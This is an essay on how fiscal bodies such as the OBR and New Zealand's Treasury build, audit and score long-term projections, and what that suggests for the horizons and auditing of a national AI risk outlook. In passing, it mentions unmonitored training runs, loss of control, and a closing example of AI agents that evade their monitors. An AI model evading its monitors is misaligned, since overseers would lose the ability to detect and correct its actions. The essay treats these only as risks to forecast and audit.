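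The size of a forecast error is therefore weak evidence of a forecaster's skill until someone has sorted out the causes. The OBR tries to separate errors caused by unforeseeable shocks and policy changes from those that better methods could have prevented, and from plain mistakes. It is assessing its own forecasts, but it publishes enough data for critics to challenge its conclusions. For example, some economists argue that it underestimated how much the 2024 spending increase would boost growth. The OBR tested this and found, so far, that it probably had not.

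A total can also look accurate by luck. The OBR's central scenario from July 2020 put borrowing in 2024-25 at £116 billion, which was closer to the actual figure than the forecast the OBR made four years later. But the scenario underestimated spending by £216 billion and tax receipts by £180 billion, and the two errors mostly cancelled out. An evaluator has to check the parts as well as the total, over enough years to show whether the errors tend to go in the same direction. The OBR's *Forecast evaluation report 2025* (2025) covered 15 years.

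An AI risk outlook would probably include forecasts of a different sort, giving the probability that something will happen by a certain date. The usual way to mark these is the Brier score, named after the American meteorologist Glenn Brier, who proposed it for weather forecasts in 1950. The scorer writes 1 for an event that happened and 0 for one that did not, subtracts that from the stated probability, squares the gap, and averages the results:

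Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (probability − outcome)²

Suppose that an outlook had made these four invented forecasts for the following year:

| Event | Stated probability | Outcome | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| California receives a report of a critical AI safety incident | 0.9 | 1 | 0.01 |
| A model completes a cyber task of a set length | 0.7 | 1 | 0.09 |
| A developer withdraws a model for safety reasons | 0.2 | 0 | 0.04 |
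| A regulator fines a developer for late reporting | 0.4 | 1 | 0.36 |

The squared gaps add up to 0.50, and dividing by the four questions gives a score of 0.125. A perfect score is zero, and someone who answered 50% to every question would score 0.25. Most of the score comes from the fine, which the authors thought unlikely. Four questions are far too few to judge a forecaster, and an author could improve the score by picking easy ones. Someone outside the office should therefore choose the questions, and several forecasters should answer the same set.

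### Why catastrophes leave almost nothing to score

Scoring works poorly for the events that matter most. Suppose one forecaster puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 1% a year and another puts it at 0.1%. After ten years without a catastrophe, the first has a Brier score of 0.0001 and the second has 0.000001. The second forecaster's better score is very weak evidence of a better forecast, because ten years without a catastrophe would be about 90% likely even if the first forecaster were right. That probability would fall below 5% only after roughly 300 years without a catastrophe.

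If a catastrophe happened, forecasters who had put its risk that year at 1% and 0.1% would get Brier scores of about 0.98 and 0.998, where lower is better. The scores would barely differ, although one forecaster had given a risk ten times as high. Brier scores also give forecasters little incentive to be honest. A forecaster who believes the risk is 1% expects a score of 0.0099 for reporting 1% and 0.01 for reporting zero. That difference may be too small to deter a forecaster who thinks a minister would prefer to hear zero.

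Other scoring rules penalize false confidence more heavily. The logarithmic score gives an infinite penalty for calling an event impossible if it then happens. But this rule, too, can only be used where there are events to score, and some of those events would leave few survivors to read the results. AI also has no counterpart to the geological record of supereruptions.

An auditor could instead score the authors' forecasts of smaller events, such as near misses, thefts of model weights (the files that contain a trained model) or failures of monitoring. The scores would show whether the authors follow AI closely and whether events they give a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. A good record on smaller events is only weak evidence that the authors can forecast catastrophes, just as a good record of forecasting rain is weak evidence that someone can forecast asteroid strikes.

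### What someone could verify in an AI risk outlook

Much of the evidence in an AI outlook would concern past events, so an auditor could check it. The table covers the case where the law gives auditors access to company records.

| Evidence | What a checker could confirm | Who could do it | What would remain unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident counts | The incidents took place and fit the legal definition | National audit office | Incidents that nobody noticed |
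| Test results | The same model gets a similar result in a second run | A testing institute that did not run the first test | Whether the model behaves the same way in real use |
| Company disclosures | The company followed its published safety rules | Audit firm or regulator | Whether the rules are strict enough |
| Scenarios and models | The authors disclosed their assumptions, and the results follow from them | Outside technical panel | Whether the model leaves out something important |
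| Past probabilities | The Brier score on events with known outcomes | Statisticians outside the office | The accuracy of estimates for catastrophes |

Incident counts would be the most familiar part of the outlook for an auditor to check, but the main danger is that companies report too few incidents, and checking the reported ones would not reveal this. The auditor should also take a random sample of alerts from a company's monitoring system and find out whether the serious ones were included in the official count. Even this check fails where there is no monitoring, as with the training runs at OpenAI that METR found unmonitored. The outlook should therefore publish the share of activity that companies monitor next to the number of incidents. Otherwise a company that improves its monitoring would appear to have become more dangerous.

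To check test results, a second laboratory has to repeat a sample of the tests. If AISI supplied the measurements, it could not also check them independently, so an institute in another country or a non-profit such as METR would have to do so. Developers would have to keep old versions of their models available so that the tests could be repeated. AI models can also give different answers to the same question, so the two laboratories should agree beforehand on how large a difference between their results counts as a failure.

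Auditors should closely examine any trend that the authors fit to the results. At AISI's doubling time of five months, the cyber tasks that models can complete would become about 150 times as long in three years, but at six months they would become only 64 times as long. Whether the authors get five months or six could depend on which models they include and how they estimate the time a person would need for each task. The report should disclose both choices among its assumptions and give the result under each alternative.

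Company promises raise the same difficulty as Medicare projections. An outlook's baseline might assume that developers will follow their published safety frameworks, some of which commit them to hold back a model if it proves too dangerous. An auditor could check whether a company ran the promised tests last year and who approved the release, but not whether it would hold back a profitable model next year while a rival was releasing one. The outlook could follow the American alternative projection for Medicare and include a second version of the baseline in which companies break their promises.

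Ministers and companies would still want to call the whole outlook "independently audited". The fiscal reports suggest that this phrase would mislead people unless the auditor listed what it covered. An honest description might state that the audit office traced the incident counts to company records, that a second laboratory repeated one test in ten, and that an outside panel found the assumptions clearly disclosed but disagreed with two of them. It would also state that nobody had verified the probabilities of catastrophe. The law should also allow publication when the auditor issues a disclaimer of opinion, because otherwise a company could block the outlook by withholding its records.

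The timing of the checks matters more for AI than for pensions. Van Geest's review of the OBR took almost nine months from commission to publication, according to Parallel Parliament's *Office for Budget Responsibility* (2025). New Zealand's last commentary came out five and a half months after the statement, and in that time AISI's measure of cyber ability would have doubled. An AI office would do better to have auditors check counts and test results before publication, since readers will act on those first. The technical panel could take longer to review the models and assumptions, as long as it finished in time to inform the next edition.

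## How do fiscal reports project decades ahead, and how accurate have they been?

To estimate government debt decades ahead, fiscal forecasters project the population, work out what people of each age cost the state and pay in tax, forecast economic growth, decide what counts as unchanged policy, and calculate the debt that results from the projected deficits. The Office for Budget Responsibility published all of these steps in its July 2026 report.

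### From population to spending

The OBR takes its population figures from the Office for National Statistics, the UK's official statistics agency. These assume that women have an average of about 1.4 children, life expectancy rises from around 81½ years to more than 86½, and 230,000 more people arrive than leave each year. The population then peaks at just under 73 million in the mid-2050s and falls to about 71½ million by 2075. The median age rises from 40 to 49, which matters more for the budget than the change in population size.

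The OBR then estimates how much an average person of each age receives from the state and pays in tax. Children receive more than they pay, partly because of school. People become net contributors at about 21 and net recipients again at about 67. The OBR multiplies these amounts by the projected number of people at each age to get a total for each of the main taxes and services.

Those totals mean little without the size of the economy, so the OBR also projects GDP, using a standard growth formula:

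Output = A × (private capital)^0.23 × (public capital)^0.10 × (hours worked)^0.67

The exponents show how much each ingredient affects output. For example, 1% more hours worked adds about 0.67%. A stands for total factor productivity, the efficiency with which an economy combines workers and equipment. The OBR assumes that A grows by 1% a year in the long run, because the formula doesn't explain its growth. The workforce barely grows over the 50 years, so nearly all economic growth has to come from output per hour, which the OBR expects to rise by an average of 1.4% a year. Output per hour has risen by about 0.5% a year since the 2008 financial crisis, so the baseline depends on a substantial recovery in productivity growth.

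The OBR must then decide what counts as unchanged policy. By default, it keeps each tax and each area of spending at a constant share of GDP, adjusted only for changes in the population's age. Firm commitments override the default, such as the government's promise to raise defence spending to 3.5% of GDP by 2035. The projection also extends some commitments beyond what the government has promised. For example, the "triple lock" raises the state pension each year by the highest of inflation, earnings growth or 2.5%. Ministers have promised to keep it only until the end of this Parliament, but the OBR keeps it in the projection for the full 50 years, where it accounts for about a third of the projected rise in pension spending.

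Health spending rises most, from about 8% of GDP to 13%. It grows 2.5% a year after inflation, and ageing accounts for only 0.4 percentage points of that growth. Rising national income accounts for 1.2 points. Other cost pressures account for about 1 point, largely because productivity grows more slowly in health care than elsewhere. Without those other pressures, health would take only about 9% of GDP in 2075-76. If technology makes hospitals much more efficient, the baseline could therefore be too high even if the population projections are right.

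### The debt equation

Total spending before interest rises from 40% of GDP in 2030-31 to 49% in 2075-76, while revenue stays at about 41%. The difference between revenue and spending before interest is the primary balance. One equation turns it into debt:

d(t) = d(t−1) × (1 + r) / (1 + g) − p(t)

Here d is debt as a share of GDP, r is the average interest rate on the debt, g is the growth of GDP in cash terms, and p is the primary balance, which is positive when the government runs a surplus.

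If debt is 95% of GDP, the interest rate is 4.5% and GDP grows by 3.5%, a government with a balanced primary budget would have debt of 95 × 1.045 / 1.035 = 95.9% of GDP a year later. Interest adds to the debt slightly faster than growth shrinks it relative to GDP, so the government needs a primary surplus of about 0.9% of GDP to hold debt at 95%. With an interest rate of 5.5%, it would need about 1.8%. If the interest rate were 3.5% and growth were 4.5%, the government could run a primary deficit of about 0.9% of GDP every year and debt would stay at 95%.

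The gap between r and g therefore matters enormously, and history is a poor guide to it. In peacetime Britain it has ranged from 10 percentage points in the early 1930s to minus 10 in the mid-1970s. The OBR assumes that it settles at about half a point, which is at the top of its long-run average range. The baseline then looks like this, in percentages of GDP:

| | 2030-31 | 2045-46 | 2055-56 | 2065-66 | 2075-76 |
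|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spending before interest | 39.8 | 42.0 | 44.1 | 46.5 | 48.6 |
| Revenue before interest receipts | 41.3 | 40.8 | 41.1 | 41.4 | 41.3 |
| Primary balance | 1.5 | −1.2 | −3.0 | −5.1 | −7.3 |
| Net interest | 3.1 | 5.0 | 6.5 | 8.7 | 12.2 |
| Debt | 95 | 117 | 154 | 215 | 300 |

If debt followed this path, lenders would probably demand an interest rate more than half a point above growth. The baseline's 300% figure leaves out this response, which is one of the main reasons debt could never get that high. When the OBR used a separate model to estimate the effect of rising debt on interest rates, rates ended up 2.2 points higher than they would with stable debt, and GDP per person was 14% lower.

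### What changes the answer

The OBR reruns the calculation with different assumptions. The last column of the table gives the fiscal gap, which here means the permanent improvement in the primary balance from 2031-32 that would bring debt to 95% of GDP in 2075-76.

| Scenario | Change from the baseline | Debt in 2075-76, % of GDP | Fiscal gap, % of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | None | 300 | 3.8 |
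| Higher productivity | Output per hour grows 0.4 points a year faster | 180 | 1.8 |
| Lower productivity | Output per hour grows 1.2 points a year more slowly | Rises almost 2½ times as fast as in the baseline | 8.6 |
| Higher starting deficit | The primary balance does not improve by 2030-31 | About 490 | 7.3 |
| Higher starting deficit and shocks | In addition, a major shock every nine years adds about 10% of GDP to debt | 540 | 8.2 |
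| Larger population | More births and fewer deaths | 340 | 4.8 |
| Cheaper health care | No extra cost pressures | 190 | 1.8 |

Faster productivity growth reduces debt much less than the table suggests if the government spends the proceeds. The higher-productivity scenario assumes that large parts of public spending grow no faster than in the baseline, so they shrink as a share of GDP. British governments have not usually held spending down in this way, and when the OBR instead keeps total spending at its baseline share of GDP, debt falls only slightly. The lower-productivity scenario continues the productivity record since 2009, which is plausible, but it assumes that ministers would not cut their spending plans as the economy fell further behind.

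The higher-deficit scenario deserves more attention than it usually gets. The New Zealand Treasury (2026) warns that projections depend heavily on the forecasts they start from. The British baseline starts from a forecast that the government will turn a primary deficit of 1.4% of GDP into a surplus of 1.5% by 2030-31, which would be the largest since 2000-01. Successive governments have announced similar plans since the pandemic and then postponed them. If this government does the same, the fiscal gap almost doubles, even if the assumptions about later decades stay the same.

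The baseline also assumes that no recession, war or pandemic occurs for half a century. Major shocks nearly always add to debt, so leaving them out makes the baseline too optimistic, while assuming that governments never respond to rising debt makes it too pessimistic. There is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel out.

### The cost of delay

The OBR's main message is that early action costs less. In the baseline, the government could close the fiscal gap with an adjustment of 3.8% of GDP in 2031-32, about as much as it will raise from corporation tax. If it waited until 2052-53, it would need about 8%, almost as much as total departmental spending on health. Under a gradual approach, the government would increase the adjustment by roughly 1.5% of GDP every ten years and reach 7.3% in the final decade.

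Most of the difference comes from the number of years left. Acting at once gives the government 45 years to bring debt down to the target, and waiting gives it 24. An adjustment of 3.8% of GDP over 45 years adds up to 171% of a year's GDP, while 8% over 24 years adds up to 192%. Delay raises this rough total by only about an eighth, but it doubles the annual cost and puts all of it on people who work and use public services after 2052. In this calculation, then, the main reason to act early is fairness between generations. The OBR argues that delay would actually cost more than this, because the calculation leaves out higher interest rates and the risk that investors suddenly lose confidence.

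New Zealand's Office of the Auditor-General was more cautious in its 2022 commentary. It cited the economists Jason Furman and Lawrence Summers to argue against making important changes too early when uncertainty is high, because the costs and benefits are then hard to judge. The OBR's figures give this some support. The fiscal gap in its scenarios ranges from 1.1% of GDP, if tax thresholds rise only with prices, to 8.6%. A government that closed the baseline gap immediately could therefore do more than three times what was necessary, or less than half. But Furman and Summers were writing in 2021 about an era of low interest rates. Britain now pays more on ten-year bonds than any other G7 country, which makes waiting harder to defend.

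Even an immediate adjustment of 3.8% of GDP would not stop debt from rising permanently. The baseline primary deficit reaches 7.3% of GDP in 2075-76, so it would still be about 3.5% after the adjustment. Debt would fall below 95% of GDP for a while, return to 95% in the final year and keep rising after that. The size of the fiscal gap therefore depends on the end year used to calculate it.

### New Zealand's moving date

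The Office of the Auditor-General's *Previous statements on New Zealand's long-term financial position* describes the Treasury's first two long-term statements, and later documents cover the others. The table omits the 2013 statement.

| Statement | Projected debt, % of GDP | Year |
|---|---|---|
| 2006 | About 30 (gross) | About 2030 |
| 2009 | 223 (net) | 2050 |
| 2016 | 206 (net) | 2060 |
| 2021 | 197 (net) | 2061 |
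| 2025 | About 200 (net) | 2065 |

The 2006 figure is not directly comparable with the later ones because it is for a much earlier year and measures gross debt, which does not subtract the government's financial assets. From 2009 onwards, projected debt stays near 200% while the date moves 15 years later. That shift is mostly a result of the method rather than a sign of progress. Each statement projects about 40 years ahead from a new starting point, and over that period borrowing to cover the cost of ageing brings debt to roughly the same level, whatever the state of the government's finances at the start.

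In its first long-term fiscal statement, in 2006, the New Zealand Treasury expected gross debt to reach only about 30% of GDP around 2030. *Financial Statements of the Government of New Zealand* (2025) reports that net debt, normally the smaller measure, was already 41.8% of GDP in June 2025. On that evidence, the 2006 statement was much too optimistic about its first 20 years.

Several of its assumptions were nevertheless too gloomy, as the economist Julie Fry points out in *Fiscal Implications of Population Change* (2026). The Treasury has raised its assumption for net migration from 10,000 people a year in 2006 to 45,300 in 2025 and cut its interest rate assumption from 6% to 4.3%. More people moved to New Zealand than it expected, so the population aged more slowly. More people over 65 stayed in work, the cost of the public pension rose more slowly as a share of GDP, and the government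 paid lower interest rates. All of these changes should have produced less debt.

Shocks and policy outweighed them:

- **Shocks.** The financial crisis, the Canterbury earthquakes, Covid and severe storms all raised spending or reduced revenue. The New Zealand Treasury's *Te Ara Mokopuna 2025* (2025) puts the cost of responding to economic shocks at about 10% of GDP per decade since the late 1980s.
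- **Policy.** Governments did not save enough between shocks to keep debt steady. They also collected less tax as a share of GDP than the 2006 statement had projected, and spent more outside health, pensions and education.
- **Productivity.** It grew more slowly than expected, although better prices for New Zealand's exports relative to its imports made up for some of this.

These categories overlap. An earthquake is a shock, but paying for the repairs by borrowing instead of through tax is a choice. Fry sees the choice as decisive because the 2006 projection showed surpluses that governments could have saved for when the population was older.

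The change between the 2016 and 2021 statements is a cleaner example of model revision. Projected debt fell from 206% to 197% of GDP, mainly because the Treasury raised its assumed net migration from 12,000 to 25,000 a year and cut its assumptions for productivity growth from 1.5% to 1% and for the long-run interest rate from 5.3% to 4.3%. The Office of the Auditor-General questioned how far readers could rely on policy choices drawn from projections so sensitive to their assumptions.

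In New Zealand's model, the revision to slower productivity growth reduced projected debt, because health workers' wages then rise more slowly and hospitals cost less. In the OBR's scenarios, slower productivity growth raises debt sharply, because much of public spending keeps its real value while the economy grows more slowly. The two offices differ less on how economies work than on what governments do when growth disappoints, which is a political judgement that readers could easily mistake for a technical one.

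In 2019 Croaking Cassandra noted that the 2009 statement had implied public health spending of about 7.3% of GDP by 2020, while the Budget figure was about 6%. The blogger concluded that governments adjust as they go along and that the outlook is easier to change than the statements suggest. That was a reasonable reading at the time, but the 2025 statement started from health spending of 7.1% of GDP. The 2009 projection may have been several years early, or the pandemic may have pushed up spending for reasons unrelated to the model.

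The general direction of the projections has held up much better than the numbers. Bell (2026) notes in *The 2025 Long-term Fiscal Model* that debt rises relative to GDP in every version of the Treasury's model across all six statements. Louverdis and Smith (2025) found in *Long-term Fiscal Statements* that the Treasury advised some form of policy adjustment in each of the first five, and they add that better productivity would help but would not solve the problem alone. This agreement is some evidence for the trend, but the six statements are not independent confirmations, because the Treasury built every model and kept the same basic approach.

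### Stable totals, unstable parts

The Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) changed its baseline projection of UK public debt in 2075-76 only slightly between 2024 and 2026, from 294% to 300% of GDP. The change was small because revisions totalling 225 percentage points mostly offset each other. New population figures added 71 points, and policy commitments, mainly on defence, added 45. New estimates of tax and spending at each age, replacing many that dated from the mid-2000s, subtracted 63. A better starting position subtracted 39, and other modelling changes subtracted 7.

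The next set of revisions may not cancel out as neatly. Even the population projection, supposedly the reliable part of a long-term forecast, can change sharply: the OBR's figure for the 2070s fell by around 10 million people in two years, mostly because the official statisticians now expect lower migration. Its 2018 and 2024 reports projected population growth throughout the 50 years, while those of 2022 and 2026 projected a peak and then a fall. The number of people who will reach 80 by 2050 is fairly predictable, but the number of workers supporting them depends heavily on migration policy, which can change with a single election.

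The CBO's projections have changed more visibly. In 2021 it projected that federal debt would reach 202% of GDP in 2051. In March 2025 it projected 156% for 2055, and it now projects 172% for that year. Part of the latest rise comes from the CBO's rule that its baseline follows current law. In March 2025, many of the 2017 tax cuts were due to expire at the end of the year, so the CBO counted the extra revenue. Congress then extended most of those cuts in July. The March projection correctly applied a law that many people expected Congress to change, and it wasn't meant to predict what Congress would do.

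### Projections that should prove wrong

The OBR considers it almost certain that future governments would act before debt reached the levels in its scenarios. The launch slides for the *2026 Fiscal risks and sustainability report* (Josephs and Miles, 2026) include the words "Not forecasts" in both the introduction and the conclusions. Iain Rennie, Secretary to the New Zealand Treasury, told interest.co.nz that without policy changes he expected pressure to adjust to build gradually within about ten years, and that his department was not predicting 40 years of calm followed by "Armageddon".

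If a warning prompts a government to act, it therefore becomes hard to tell whether the warning was accurate. Suppose that British debt stands at 110% of GDP in 2075. Ministers may have acted on the OBR's reports, or bond investors may have forced them to act without their having read the reports. Or the OBR may have overestimated the cost of health care, and the problem was never as large as it looked. The debt figure would be the same in all three cases.

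A fairer test is to rerun the old model with the policies that governments adopted in place of the assumed ones, add the shocks that occurred, and compare the result with actual debt. Any remaining difference is the model's own error. This is possible in New Zealand because the Treasury has always published its main long-term model in full alongside the statement. Checkers would still have to judge which spending was a response to a shock and which ministers would have chosen anyway. They can also score the projections that fiscal policy affects least, such as the number of people over 80.

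Over the first 20 years of New Zealand's reports, debt turned out higher than projected, so the gap can't be explained by governments heeding the warning and reducing debt. A defender of the reports can say that the projections were right about the pressures and that governments ignored them. But if lower debt proves that the warning worked and higher debt proves that governments ignored it, no result could ever count against the projections.

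An AI risk outlook would face the same difficulty more severely, because AI risk has no counterpart to the debt equation and critics could reject the method as well as the inputs. If an outlook warned about a weakness and developers then fixed it, the warning would look like a false alarm after a quiet year. To guard against this, each edition could list the laws, safeguards and company practices that its baseline assumes, with a date beside each one. Reviewers could then check which of these had changed before deciding whether the warning was wrong.

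## How far ahead should an AI risk outlook look, and how often should it appear?

Fiscal forecasters can look 40 or 50 years ahead because the future pensioners are already alive. The number of future workers is much less certain, because well over half of the people who will be of working age in 2075-76, the last year of the OBR's projection, have not been born yet. The taxes they will pay depend on future births and migration.

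Convention also affects how far ahead fiscal reports look. The OECD's *Fiscal Futures, Institutional Budget Reforms, and Their Effects* (2009) links the long term to effects across generations, and puts a generation at 30 to 40 years. Of the 21 countries it listed, 13 projected 41 to 50 years ahead, while Korea projected 25 and the Netherlands about 100.

### What is already settled about AI

Fiscal reports can project pension spending because the future pensioners are already alive. The closest equivalent for AI is data centres under construction. A company needs land, a power connection and chips before it can open one, so current construction gives a fair idea of the computing power available in two or three years. Grid operators know who has applied for a connection, so a government could collect much of this information without asking AI companies. In Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues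 (2025), *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, a panel of AI specialists and skilled forecasters expected AI to use 7% of US electricity by 2030.

A company can cancel a half-built data centre, and developers keep finding ways to get more from the same chips. Although a count of data centres helps an electricity company plan how much power to supply, a minister can't use it to judge whether the models inside will help someone make a weapon.

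The speed at which organisations adopt new tools changes more slowly. The Knight First Amendment Institute's 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* argues that in high-stakes fields adoption lags decades behind invention. *The Jagged Global Economy* (2026) found that an estimate of how far AI could affect a country's work explained 61% to 81% of the variation in AI use across countries, depending on the source of the usage data. The estimate helps to show which countries will use AI most, but not how fast any of them will change. A hospital worker's use of a chatbot also doesn't show that the hospital has reorganised its wards around AI.

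So the firm part of an AI outlook probably lasts two or three years for computing power and perhaps longer for slow-moving institutions.

### How AI forecasts have done

In 2022 the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament collected predictions from 169 people, including experts on the threats in question and superforecasters, who had made very accurate predictions in earlier contests. By the time of the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the 172 questions had known outcomes. A later survey asked 421 people, mostly junior AI professionals, to predict AI progress by the end of 2025, and Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compared their median answers with the results. The expert panel that made the electricity estimate also answers new questions regularly. In spring 2026 it forecast the length, in human expert time,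 of the longest software task that an AI model would complete 80% of the time by the end of the year, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 2022: AI reaches gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | Superforecasters 2.3%, experts 8.6% | It did, in July 2025 |
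| 2022: AI does as well as it did on MATH, a test of mathematics | Superforecasters 9.3%, experts 21.4% | It did |
| Best score on FrontierMath, a harder mathematics test, at the end of 2025 | 40% | 40.7% |
| Best score on Cybench, a test of hacking skills, at the end of 2025 | 62% | 82% |
| OpenAI raises its rating of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk to "high" in 2025 | 30% | It did |
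| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025 | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Share of Americans who name technology as the country's biggest problem in 2025 | 2% | About 0.6% |
| Spring 2026: longest software task at 80% success by the end of 2026 | Experts 3.4 hours, superforecasters 3.5 | 3.1 hours by 8 May 2026 |

One-year forecasts of test scores were mostly good, except for hacking. Forecasts of real-world effects were worse. The revenue error came partly from the survey, which gave respondents a starting figure that was several months out of date. Even with the right figure, the yearly growth of two to three times that many of them assumed would have produced at most about $19 billion. On biology, many respondents doubted that models would soon give real help to people without expert training. Respondents underestimated the hacking scores and the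 biological risk even though three-quarters of them saw more than a 10% chance that human-level AI would lead to something as bad as extinction. An AI risk outlook would need to get those measures right.

Forecasters err in both directions. Participants in the 2022 tournament were too optimistic about cheap green hydrogen and about capturing carbon dioxide from the air. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored AI predictions over 18 months and found that superforecasters and the public greatly underestimated progress, researchers somewhat underestimated it, and AI company leaders slightly overestimated it. Todd, whose own forecasts were also too slow, estimates that what company leaders promised in six months usually took six to 18 months. But these AI forecasts all cover the same period of rapid progress, so they are closer to one test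 than to many.

Two other results from the tournament should worry anyone planning a long horizon. Individual forecasters did no better than a simple rule that extended the existing trend, although the median of the whole group beat most individuals. Forecasters' accuracy on the short-term questions also had almost no correlation with their views on extinction and other long-term risks.

There is little evidence about AI forecasts that run longer than a few years, because few have come due. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) describes a 2019 tournament with questions that ran from six months to more than six years. By June 2023, 69 of the 111 questions had clear answers. Fiscal bodies, by contrast, can look back at 20 years of New Zealand projections.

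### A test that ran out of room

FrontierMath Tier 4 is the hardest part of a mathematics test run by the research group Epoch AI. When it launched in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. GPT-5 Pro then reached 13%, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, and GPT-5.4 Pro later reached 38%, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on a revised version, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. Traders in a small online prediction market, Manifold's *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score*, had at one point put the chance of a score of 90% or more by the end of 2026 at 4%.

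Some of the rise came from repairs to the test. Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026) reports that an audit found errors in 42% of the original problems, and that scores rose across the board once Epoch AI corrected them in June 2026. OpenAI also paid for the test and can see 28 of the 48 original Tier 4 problems, but GPT-5.4 Pro solved 55% of the problems OpenAI could not see and only 25% of the others. Neither the repairs nor OpenAI's access comes close to explaining a rise from 5% to 97.6% in 14 months.

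Tier 4 is a poor indicator for an outlook because it can no longer show progress. If a national report had used it as its main indicator in 2025, the 2026 edition would have had to replace it, and readers could not have compared the two editions. Measures with no upper limit, such as the length of task a model can complete, stay useful for longer.

### Questions that resolve the wrong way

In 2025 the expert panel also estimated the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven mathematical questions that each carry a $1 million prize. The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave about 20% by 2030, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. Experts gave 60% by 2040. On the forecasting site Metaculus, 17 forecasters expected an AI to solve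 one alone, with a proof in a peer-reviewed journal, in December 2035 (Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024)).

At the beginning of 2025 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said his company might be a year and a half from solving one of the seven Millennium problems. In November 2026 mathematicians had a machine-checked proof of one of them, the 167-year-old Riemann hypothesis, and AI had helped to produce it (VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026)). Hassabis's estimate was only a few months off, though the proof came from a rival's model.

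The panel's question will nevertheless resolve as "no" for 2027. Its rules count a problem as solved only when the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the prize, accepts the solution, and the institute waits at least two years after publication. Dan Mayland, a superforecaster on the panel, noticed this rule and gave 2% for 2027. He will score very well, even though the event had already happened for a minister's purposes.

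Vague predictions are hard to score. *State of AI Report*, a yearly review by the investor Nathan Benaich, scores its own predictions, and it counted two of last year's ten as right, five as partly right and three as wrong. But Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, points out that its newest list ends with "AGI 2027" and doesn't define AGI, or artificial general intelligence, so whoever scores that prediction will have to decide what it meant.

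### Two years or twenty-five

Demis Hassabis expects AGI, which he defines as a system with all the cognitive abilities of the human mind, in two to three years (Kanchwala, 2026, *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*). He had said in April 2026 that AGI was very likely within five years, and in June that it was three to five years away (澎湃新闻, 2026, *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现*). Shane Legg, another of DeepMind's founders, said in November that "Minimal AGI" was more than 50% likely before 2028 and gave a provisional figure of 65%.

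The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave 2050, and the median superforecaster 2047. These dates assume that it happens this century, which both thought about 80% likely. Under the panel's demanding definition, the system must beat nine out of ten professionals on at least 90% of the useful desk work in every occupation, at no more than five times the cost of a person. The forecast date is also the year when most of the panel would agree that such a system exists, which could be some time after it is built. The gap between 2028 and 2050 therefore reflects both different definitions and real disagreement. The panel's experts gave only a 25% chance of a date before 2039.

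Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, accept that AI is transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, but they argue that people and organisations will set the pace of its effects. AI may speed up drug discovery, for example, but a new drug still has to go through years of clinical trials. They also see a growing gap between tasks where success is easy to check and open-ended ones. In their tests, expert reviewers rejected research papers written by AI agents. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis does not contradict this view, since a computer can check a proof line by line. Hassabis could reply that his two to three years allow time for open-ended work to improve, and he may be right, but on that point he has only a prediction to set against their test result.

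In one respect, the surveys do support those who expect faster progress. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* finds that researchers' estimates have moved consistently towards earlier dates. A forecaster who expects to move a date earlier next year should move it now, so the current medians may still be too late.

How much the disagreement matters depends on the risk. If Kapoor and colleagues are right that organisations adopt AI slowly, job losses will spread more gradually than the technology would allow. But criminals can adopt AI without a procurement process, and AI companies use their own newest models first, so misuse and loss of control could arrive at closer to the speed Hassabis expects. Slow organisations could also make some dangers worse, because a hospital that takes five years to adopt AI may take as long to replace the software that AI has learned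 to attack.

### One long horizon, a short one, or three bands

An outlook with a single 40-year horizon would match the fiscal reports and give the OBR a projection to cost, but it would be almost impossible to calculate. AISI found that the length of cyber tasks models can complete, measured by how long they take a person, doubled every five months. If the doubling time were six months instead, the task length projected for 40 years from now would be smaller by a factor of about 65,000.

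| Years ahead | Doubling every five months | Doubling every six months |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 28 hours | 16 hours |
| 5 | 4,096 hours, about two working years | 1,024 hours, about half a working year |
| 10 | About 8,400 working years | About 520 working years |

At two years, the two projections are close enough that a minister could treat them as the same. At five years they differ by a factor of four, but both describe a system that could handle a serious project alone. By ten years the projections are meaningless, and growth would surely have changed pace long before then.

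A two-year horizon avoids this and means forecasts can be scored soon. But it would miss most of the purpose of a legal duty, which is to make a government discuss harms that fall after the next election. Some decisions also have effects that last much longer than two years. A child who starts school in 2026 will look for a job around 2040, and a power station opened in 2030 will run for decades.

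Three bands would suit AI better, with each band making a different kind of statement:

- **Up to two years: forecasts.** The authors give probabilities for events that others can later score. The record above supports a horizon this short. One-year forecasts of test scores were mostly close, and the three-year forecasts from 2022 were badly wrong.
- **Up to five years: projections.** The authors calculate what follows if measured trends and current safeguards continue. Five years covers the computing power that companies are already building and the longest possible British parliament.
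- **Beyond five years: scenarios.** The authors describe several futures without saying which they expect. They could attach conditional estimates, as the expert panel did for the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), where its members judged the danger to 2050 under different assumed speeds of AI progress.

Each major risk should appear in all three bands. Otherwise authors could put loss of control in the scenario chapter because it sounds distant, and nobody would score them on it. Hassabis estimates that systems capable of it will exist within three years. Even someone who thinks he is wrong can forecast the smaller events that would come first, such as agents that evade their monitors.

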